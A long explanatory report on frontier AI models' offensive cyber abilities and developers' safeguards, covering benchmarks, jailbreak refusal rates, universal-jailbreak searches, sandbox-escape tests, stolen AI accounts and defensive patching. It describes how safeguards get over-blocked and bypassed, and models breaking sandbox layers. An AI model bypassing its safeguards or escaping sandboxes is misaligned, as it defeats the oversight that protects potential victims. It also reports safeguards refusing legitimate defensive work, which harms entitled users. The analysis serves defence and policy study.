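Astra averaged 52% on the evasion tasks, and the results suggest a pattern somewhere between an even chance at every task and certain success at about half of them. It solved 20 of the 22 tasks in the full set at least once, and it never failed at the other kinds of task, so the two it never solved must both be evasion tasks. Predictable results would be more useful to an attacker, who could learn which defences the model reliably gets past and avoid companies that use others. With only 22 tasks in total, Irregular could also have missed a modest improvement.

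### Why OpenAI and Irregular reached different conclusions

OpenAI's successes against a hardened browser and operating system seem to contradict Irregular's conclusion. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's system card shows that they tested Astra under very different conditions.

| | OpenAI's expert-led tests | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | One browser and one operating system | 226 challenges |
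| Information | Source code and web access | Fixed for each challenge, without public internet access |
| Time | 12 hours for the operating system, 41 for the browser | Fixed time or token budget |
| Helper agents | Up to 64 | Not given |

The extra computation probably helped a lot. AISI's range tests had already shown that models get further with more tokens, and 64 agents can try many ideas at once.

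The source code may have helped less. OpenAI also tested whether Astra could work out how programs behave without their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of these challenges when allowed four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. The source code of several major browsers and operating systems is public, so a real attacker would often have it too.

OpenAI's two successes also covered only part of an attack. The browser exploit worked once the browser had opened a prepared file, so an attacker would still have to get a victim to open that file. The operating system exploit required an ordinary user's account on the machine. Either exploit would be valuable to an intruder, but neither amounts to breaking into a well-run company.

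Breaking one protection doesn't necessarily defeat a target that has several. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests models on 22 pieces of software similar to those in its own internal systems. Astra got past 10 and Sol got past one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this first layer because there are further barriers behind it, such as virtual machines. If an attacker had to break three layers and had Astra's 45% success rate at each, they would get through all three about 9% of the time. The real figure could be higher if one flaw affected several layers, or lower if the inner layers were stronger.

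OpenAI's conditions are more realistic for judging what a state hacking team could do with Astra, because such a team can choose its target and spend freely. Irregular's results better indicate how often Astra succeeds across many kinds of system on a limited budget. Together, the results suggest that Astra can break some hardened software, but not reliably.

### Exploiting known flaws and finding new ones

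In April, Anthropic had made a similar claim, that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both finding and exploiting flaws, and sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats the two skills separately.

The research organisation found a real jump in exploitation ability. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models equal because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

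The index is weaker evidence about well-defended targets. Much of the jump came from a few tests, including ExploitGym, which disables standard protections, and AISI's ranges, which had no active defenders. ExploitBench, another of these tests, keeps the standard protections on.

Epoch AI was less sure about models' ability to find flaws. It knew of no benchmark for this skill that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Instead, it counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

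The most relevant case for hardened software is curl, a widely used code library that people and AI tools had already checked many times. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did significantly better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview may have been no better at finding flaws, or curl may have had few left. If few were left, the earlier checks had made curl a hard target even for a much stronger model.

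Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. This saves time for defenders and would do the same for attackers.

The FrontierCyber benchmark has since provided some of the missing evidence. Astra found several zero-days that Sol missed. Both models attempted the same challenges, so a surge in spending like Glasswing's is much less likely to explain the difference. The result shows that newer models have improved at finding flaws as well as exploiting them, though it doesn't settle the question about Mythos Preview.

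### What tests of ability leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that even a perfect test of ability would not measure risk. They point out that a risk assessment has to cover what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and provides part of the information needed to estimate how often. In the earlier formula for expected compromises, it helps estimate the chance of success but not the number of attackers or how many targets each one attempts.

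Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons attackers would adopt an AI tool: lower costs, larger operations, ease of use and a better chance of evading defences. The harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it enables people who couldn't attack before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Studies had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. Another organisation's count fell suddenly after March 2023, when a service that gave away free web addresses closed. They concluded that writing the emails was probably not what had limited attackers, but allowed that criminals might instead have been slow to adopt the technology.

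Testers have since answered part of the criticism. AISI published the cost of breaking through Zero Energy. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. FrontierCyber uses real systems, and the Atomic Challenges measure evasion. But the cost estimates include only the cost of running the model, not the attacker's other expenses or the risk of arrest. Results on a simulated network also don't show how much damage the same attack would do to a hospital or a bank.

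Evidence of whether attackers will use a model has to come from real attacks, not tests, and that evidence changed during the autumn of 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

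The centre's explanation supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's emphasis on costs and adoption. It said attackers were combining freely available frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Attackers therefore seem to be using AI mainly to make ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. Astra's success against a hardened browser is important evidence about future risk but explains little of this rise.

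Ordinary attacks can also work against organisations that have hardened most of their systems, since patching every machine doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a password that was left in public. In September, Martin noted that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests, they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

### What active defenders would change

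AISI, Irregular and OpenAI don't describe human defenders responding to the attack in any of the tests in the table at the start of this section. Other groups may have tested models against active defenders, but these prominent results don't show how a model performs when a defender locks the accounts it is using or disconnects the machines it controls.

Human defenders react differently each time, so testers couldn't easily repeat a run under the same conditions. Testers could instead use fixed responses, such as locking any account that triggers an alarm, or have an AI system play the defender. Fixed responses would be easier to repeat but less realistic, because a person can notice a pattern that no rule covers.

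How much defenders helped would depend heavily on how quickly they responded. Suppose an agent triggers an alarm one hour after entering Harrow's network, and somebody removes it 12 hours later. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so Harrow would probably stop an agent working at that pace. The fastest run took just over five hours, and an agent that fast would finish before it was removed. If the alarm went off on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday morning, even an agent working at the typical pace would finish with more than a day to spare.

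A security team that always responded within an hour would have stopped any of the Zero Energy runs if the agent had set off an alarm early enough. But a one-hour response might not protect a weaker network. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker sometimes gained domain administrator access within minutes.

The intrusion at Hugging Face gives some evidence. The company took about two and a half days to cut the agents off, so active defence limited the intrusion but did not prevent it. This is a single case involving hundreds of agents, so it is a poor guide to what one agent could do against a prepared team.

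The tests may also understate how stealthy a model can be, because scoring on AISI's earlier ranges did not reward avoiding alerts. A model told to stay hidden might trigger fewer alerts, but it would probably have to work more slowly or give up some routes through the network, which would give defenders more time to find it.

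## How well do AI developers' safeguards prevent misuse?

The safeguards on the best closed models now stop most requests for help with an attack, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects them to stop every determined attacker. They don't affect attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines, as the PaperCut attacker did. Safeguards mainly delay criminals' access to the newest abilities. They also hinder defenders, whose requests often look the same as an attacker's.

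### The layers

Developers combine several safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one still has to deal with the others.

| Safeguard | Information it relies on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The current conversation | The model usually can't check who is asking |
| Classifiers | The request, the answer and sometimes the model's internal activity | They can't tell whether the target's owner has agreed |
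| Monitoring of accounts | Patterns across many conversations | It doesn't cover what the user does with another company's model |
| Verified access | The customer's identity and stated work | Somebody else may be using the account |
| Bans and warnings | Evidence of an attack | They often come after the attack has begun |
| Delayed release | Tests of the unreleased model | Another developer may release something similar |

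Attackers can sometimes get around any of these safeguards.

Suppose a stranger asks GPT-6 Astra to write an exploit for Harrow Freight's login server. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse, but if it starts to answer anyway, other systems check the conversation. A fast classifier, a small AI system that sorts text into categories, decides whether the subject is cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model identifies the kind of threat involved and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

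For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. If their pattern suggests that the model is about to write harmful text, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check has finished. But OpenAI can't tell from any of these checks whether Harrow has hired the stranger to test its defences.

A series of individually acceptable requests can add up to an attack, so OpenAI assesses risk over whole campaigns. When an account looks risky enough, automated systems and sometimes staff review it. OpenAI can then make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from that account, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban them. When people use Astra through another company's product, that company can label each user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

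This kind of monitoring requires the developer to keep records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, and sometimes longer, partly to catch abuse that spans many requests. The model was Anthropic's most capable for general use when it came out in June, and customers with confidential data have to accept this retention to use it.

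Developers can use the evidence behind a ban to improve their other safeguards, although the ban doesn't undo a theft. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disabled accounts linked to several campaigns and used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems. A developer can also warn the people at risk, as Google did in May with the makers of the administration tool that criminals planned to exploit.

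Delaying a release gives the developer time to build the other safeguards. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It released Fable 5 about nine weeks later, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the release.

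### What Astra's 91.5% measures

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. To test Astra, OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts (95% confidence interval: 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test covered only the model's own refusals, because OpenAI ran it without the classifiers and account monitoring that protect the public service. The prompts were also much harder for the model to refuse than ordinary harmful requests, so the 8.5% figure doesn't measure how often criminals get what they ask for.

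The test may have been too easy because its prompts were designed for older models, while a real attacker would design new ones for Astra. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training, in case Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks in its training data.

The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise quickly:

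| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

A persistent attacker would eventually get either model to comply. But if OpenAI banned accounts after five suspicious attempts, the attacker would usually succeed with Sol before the ban, but not with Astra. A higher refusal rate makes account monitoring more useful because the attacker has to make more suspicious requests to succeed.

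Real attempts aren't independent of each other. A few kinds of prompt may work nearly every time while the rest never do. An attacker who knew which kinds worked could keep reusing them, while others could try for weeks and get nothing. OpenAI also ran a test closer to this situation, in which attackers read Astra's answers and adjusted their approach. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. OpenAI says Astra did better than earlier models.

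A single unsafe answer is rarely enough for a long intrusion. If an attack needed Astra's help at 20 steps, and each step required a new jailbreak, an attacker with an 8.5% success rate would need about 235 attempts on average. This would give monitoring systems many chances to detect the attack. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, would remove most of this protection.

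OpenAI therefore searched for universal jailbreaks, this time with all of Astra's safeguards switched on. One part of the search used as much computing as a single high-end chip would do in about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. The search found an undisclosed number of new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place.

Other results were more reassuring. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws on which Astra had scored 100% with verified access. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks that would leave Astra capable of the forbidden work, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The companies had more information than an ordinary user, including which safeguard had blocked each attempt.

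These tests are good evidence that Astra is hard to misuse, though OpenAI chose the criteria and published the results. They can't show how well Astra's safeguards would withstand a state hacking team that spent a year trying to bypass them. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### Claude Fable 5 and its successors

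Anthropic sells two versions of its strongest model. Claude Fable is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which is available to approved users, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. When Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, the user gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
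|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, lateral movement, testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block everything until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, identifying networks or people, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
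| Benign | Patching, debugging, studying logs after an attack | Allow everything |

Fable's rules are much stricter on breaking in and moving through a network than on reconnaissance. The lighter treatment of reconnaissance makes more sense for technical reconnaissance than for research on people, which can do harm without any break-in. The cyber classifiers also don't cover deception that involves no malicious software, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the subjects they exclude.

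Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attackers but also frustrates more legitimate users. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any of Anthropic's earlier models, and Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

Three days after the launch on 9 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

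According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

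The 99% figure can't be compared with Astra's 91.5%. Anthropic measured how well a classifier blocked one known technique, while OpenAI measured how well a model without classifiers resisted many techniques. No published test compares the two companies' complete safeguards, so it's unclear which model is harder to misuse.

The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0.

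Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it, in December 2021, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can find the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one model adds, but it means that a jailbreak's score falls as rival models improve, even if an attacker could do just as much damage with it.

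The safeguards on later versions of Fable interrupted fewer people. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but says the model still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards equally robust.

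A classifier can block far fewer requests without protection getting weaker. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 990 malicious ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. A better classifier could make less than half as many blocks and still block every malicious request that the old one did. A more lenient classifier would also block fewer requests, so the 60% figure alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

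### When the request comes from a defender

Telling defenders from attackers is harder for exploits and lateral movement than for reconnaissance, because mistaking an attacker for a defender does more harm. If Harrow hires a security company to test its network, the testers need help with both exploits and lateral movement.

OpenAI's tests give the clearest measure of how much legitimate work the safeguards block. They compare, on defensive tasks, Astra's standard version with Daybreak Blue, a version for verified defenders.

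| Type of task | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing defences by simulating an attack | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With standard access, therefore, Astra is almost useless for some ordinary security work. With Daybreak Blue, it can do most of that work, and it completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. But in a separate test of a broader range of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

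The safeguards sometimes affect people outside security too. OpenAI warned in its 1 September announcement that Astra might pause or stop legitimate tasks that seem to have little to do with cybersecurity, including long-running ones. It expected these interruptions to be more common at launch than it ultimately intends.

The blogger thezvi defends this trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable's safeguards interrupted roughly 5% of ordinary use, but without them Anthropic wouldn't have released the model, and customers would have had to use Opus all the time. This is a good argument for most customers but a much weaker one for security professionals, because the average doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions are distributed. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%.

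Anthropic acknowledges that its general models block most cyber work. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks and access to models including Mythos 5.1, and security teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Pogorelec writes that business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the owner fixes them. This gives customers the model's help with a defensive task without unrestricted use of it.

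Verification gives the developer information that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. But it takes time, and an identity check reveals little about what someone will do later. Verification also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves. A criminal who took over a Daybreak Blue account could get help that Astra nearly always withholds from the public. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on additional account security and continues to monitor what they do.

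Defenders can also lose access when a model is suspended. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, about 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse its decision. They argued that the ban weakened defenders while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took Fable 5's place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and its effect on the number of successful attacks is unknown. But their concern was reasonable, because everyone using Fable 5 for defence lost it while attackers could still use GLM-5.2.

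### Stolen accounts

Criminals who can't or don't want to open their own accounts can use somebody else's. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that the charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day. In one case, attackers sent a model more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Several of the victims had never activated the AI services the attackers used.

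Some thieves resell stolen access to AI models. One service gave customers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in model costs. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports, citing Google, that prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Demand has clearly grown, and stronger safeguards and more bans may have contributed by making it harder for criminals to keep their own accounts, but the prices alone can't show that.

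If an attacker uses a stolen account, Astra would still refuse harmful requests and the classifiers would still check its answers. The theft mainly defeats the safeguards that depend on identity, because the developer sees a company with a clean record and a real address. Banning the account cuts off the victim, while the thief moves on to another account. The thief also doesn't pay for computing, an expense that would otherwise limit the size of a campaign.

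Developers can't solve this problem alone, because the thefts usually begin with a customer's exposed password or key. Google advises customers to set spending limits, require stronger logins and treat any unexpected activation of an AI service as a serious security incident. A limit of $1,000 a day would have stopped a $100,000 bill at about $1,000.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, the main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which anyone who downloads the model can often remove easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In AISI's tests, safeguards barely hindered the open-weight models.

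An attacker may run an open-weight model on a victim's computers. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects an alleged China-linked group of installing such models in cloud systems it had broken into, where AI companies couldn't see the group's prompts.

Safeguards on closed models prevent less misuse when open-weight models are close to them in ability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, a narrower gap than in 2025. It compared each open-weight model with the closed models that had performed about as well on the same tests.

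| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| 32-step attack on a simulated company | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

AISI considers the 32-step attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

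The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but its low price may make up for that, since an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a Claude model.

These models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about small organisations like Harrow, since a better defensive tool protects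 only the firms that install it.

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, one as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and one as capable as Astra would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI has cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps in capability, and an evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July, supports this. According to Aspen Digital, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks but significantly below the newest closed models.

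Safeguards on a closed model matter most in the months before open-weight models catch up. During that time, defenders can use the stronger model to find and patch flaws, provided its safeguards allow this.

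## What can network owners and governments do?

Closed models are months ahead of open-weight ones, but this lead helps defenders only if software makers fix the flaws that the closed models find and network owners install the fixes. Most measures that work against AI-run attacks are old, but owners now have much less time to take them.

### The patching race

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers start turning it into an exploit while network owners start installing it. Attackers can finish within hours. Security researchers using language models had working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure, and one attacker using AI agents broke into a first victim's network less than four hours after starting.

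To fix a flaw, someone has to write a patch and every affected network owner has to install it. Writing the patch took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some owners then take weeks to install a patch or never do, as WannaCry showed.

Suppose 10,000 firms run the same login server as Harrow Freight, and every 14 days half of those still unpatched install the patch:

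share still exposed = 0.5^(days since the patch ÷ 14)

The table compares this with a faster pace, at which half of them install it every three days.

| Attack begins after | Exposed firms, half patching every 14 days | Exposed firms, half patching every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 9,900 | 9,600 |
| 1 day | 9,500 | 7,900 |
| 4 days | 8,200 | 4,000 |
| 14 days | 5,000 | 400 |

When firms patch at the slower pace, an attacker who needs four hours finds almost twice as many exposed firms as one who needs two weeks. Faster patching barely helps in the first few hours, but it halves the number of targets for an attacker who starts after four days, as the PaperCut attacker did.

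Network owners don't patch at a steady rate, partly because many work only on weekdays. PaperCut published its advisory on a Thursday, and the main campaign began the following Tuesday. That Monday was a public holiday in England, so staff there on normal hours had little more than one working day to patch. GreyNoise counted 59 compromised servers in the United Kingdom, more than in any other country except the United States.

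Attackers can also exploit a flaw before a patch exists, if they find it independently. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can expect the flaw to stay private for three months.

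The shorter deadline puts more pressure on the people who maintain free software, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic says it will send a proposed patch or workaround where it can, and will agree to longer timelines for equipment that is hard to update.

Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch comes out, down from 45, before sharing full technical details. Either delay probably gives less protection than it once did to organizations that patch slowly. The PaperCut attacker and the exploit_agent system both studied the unpatched and patched versions of the software, so they could work out much of what a detailed report would have contained.

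### Defences that still work

CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) says the agency has responded to many incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. CISA found that the frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more ways into each, but haven't changed attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. It therefore recommends familiar defences, and refers readers to guidance that Google and its incident response business, Mandiant, published in October for what they call "machine-speed intrusions".

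| Defence | Ability it mainly hinders | What Harrow could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed systems | Reconnaissance | Take an unused booking website offline |
| Fast patching and web filtering | Mass exploitation | Update the login server the same day, or disconnect it until then |
| Separate networks and limited privileges | Long-running intrusion | Keep the office printers away from the dispatch system |
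| A rehearsed response | Long-running intrusion | Let the technician disconnect any machine without asking a director |

The case for exposing less has become stronger because agents make it practical to search everywhere. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), the security researcher Florian Roth points out that agents can search forgotten websites, old interfaces between programs, and archived versions of a company's pages. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what outsiders can reach to what people need for their work. A print server is a good candidate for taking off the internet, since most of its users are in the building. The PaperCut attacker couldn't have used the two flaws directly against a server that was unreachable from the internet.

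Some systems have to stay reachable, though. Harrow's depots need to log in from outside, so its login server needs other protection, such as a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a server and blocks those that look like attacks. On 1 September, a firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the PaperCut attacker at one target. Such a firewall can protect a server its owner hasn't patched yet, and the company that runs it can add a rule for many customers at once. But the Cloudflare case is one reported success in a campaign with hundreds of victims. The attacker had plenty of easier targets, and someone determined to enter that particular organisation might have found a request the firewall didn't recognise.

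Separate networks and restricted privileges limit what an attacker can do after breaking in. GreyNoise found that the PaperCut attacker gained domain administrator access in three ways. Some victims had left powerful credentials on the print server, and others hadn't fixed flaws made public in 2021. In the remaining cases, the print software already had an administrator's rights or ran on the machine that controls the whole network, which left the attacker little to do. Print software doesn't need that much access. Owners could have prevented these takeovers with ordinary maintenance, even if they hadn't patched PaperCut in time.

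CISA also recommends login methods that a fake website can't capture, such as physical security keys. These make stolen passwords much less useful. It advises network owners to store activity logs on a separate system that an intruder can't alter. They should also watch for sudden bursts of activity, according to CISA, because AI agents tend to work fast and leave many traces.

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Roth warns that "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour", which would have been too slow for the fastest PaperCut takeovers. CISA suggests deciding in advance who may disconnect which systems. An owner could also have software disconnect a machine automatically, though a false alarm would occasionally lock out a depot.

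These measures don't guarantee safety. CISA says no single measure is enough, and the Astra models broke through AISI's Zero Energy network even though it was hardened. Ordinary defences should still stop many of the attacks CISA describes, because most attackers aren't yet using models that are as capable and have no safeguards.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access to Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, April 2026). In addition to credits for using the model, Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that support free software.

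The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate depends heavily on whether the partners that answered resemble those that didn't.

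Outsiders can't check most of this, since companies such as Microsoft often fix their own software without announcing who found the flaw. Some figures are firm, however. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In about three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

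Progress has been much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic publishes a running count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compiled the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers published a patch | 629 |

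The security company VulnCheck harshly criticized these results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It calculated that about 0.6% of the findings had been fixed, based on the 217 of 37,966 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. Cornelißen objects that the 217 leave out many patches that maintainers had published. Dividing the 629 patches by only the flaws that Anthropic had reported gives a rate of about 12%.

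The 12% figure is a fairer measure of how maintainers responded, because they can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. But attackers can still exploit a flaw that is waiting in Anthropic's queue, so the backlog VulnCheck points to is a risk. Both companies have a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

Maintainers have patched roughly 90 of these flaws a month since April. At that rate, they would need about four years to patch the other 4,458 that Anthropic has reported. This estimate probably overstates the delay, because many of the reports are recent and maintainers will reject some of them.

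Some projects reject many of the reports they receive. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but they checked only about 17% of the total. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a heavily tested code library, had found no vulnerability in 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. Six others were minor, and nine were still waiting for a decision. Every wrong report takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

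VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit Anthropic with finding. It questions whether the flaws were ever very dangerous, but the low number could also mean that owners installed the patches in time or that attackers had easier flaws to use.

Daybreak is OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. It gives verified defenders a version of Astra that did well in OpenAI's tests, but those results aren't comparable with Anthropic's count because they don't measure how many flaws in real software the defenders have fixed.

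AI can help defenders in other ways. Mythos Preview helped a bank taking part in Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified to Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that models can sort alerts and write rules for detecting new attacks. But in October, six months after starting Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

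### The cost of hurried patching

As more flaws are discovered, network owners have more patches to install. *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a November bulletin from CESNET, which runs the Czech research network, lists fixes for 318 flaws in products from the software company Atlassian and 204 in Google's Chrome browser. The work grows more slowly than the number of flaws, because one Chrome update fixes all 204. But each update to a business system can break something that depends on that system.

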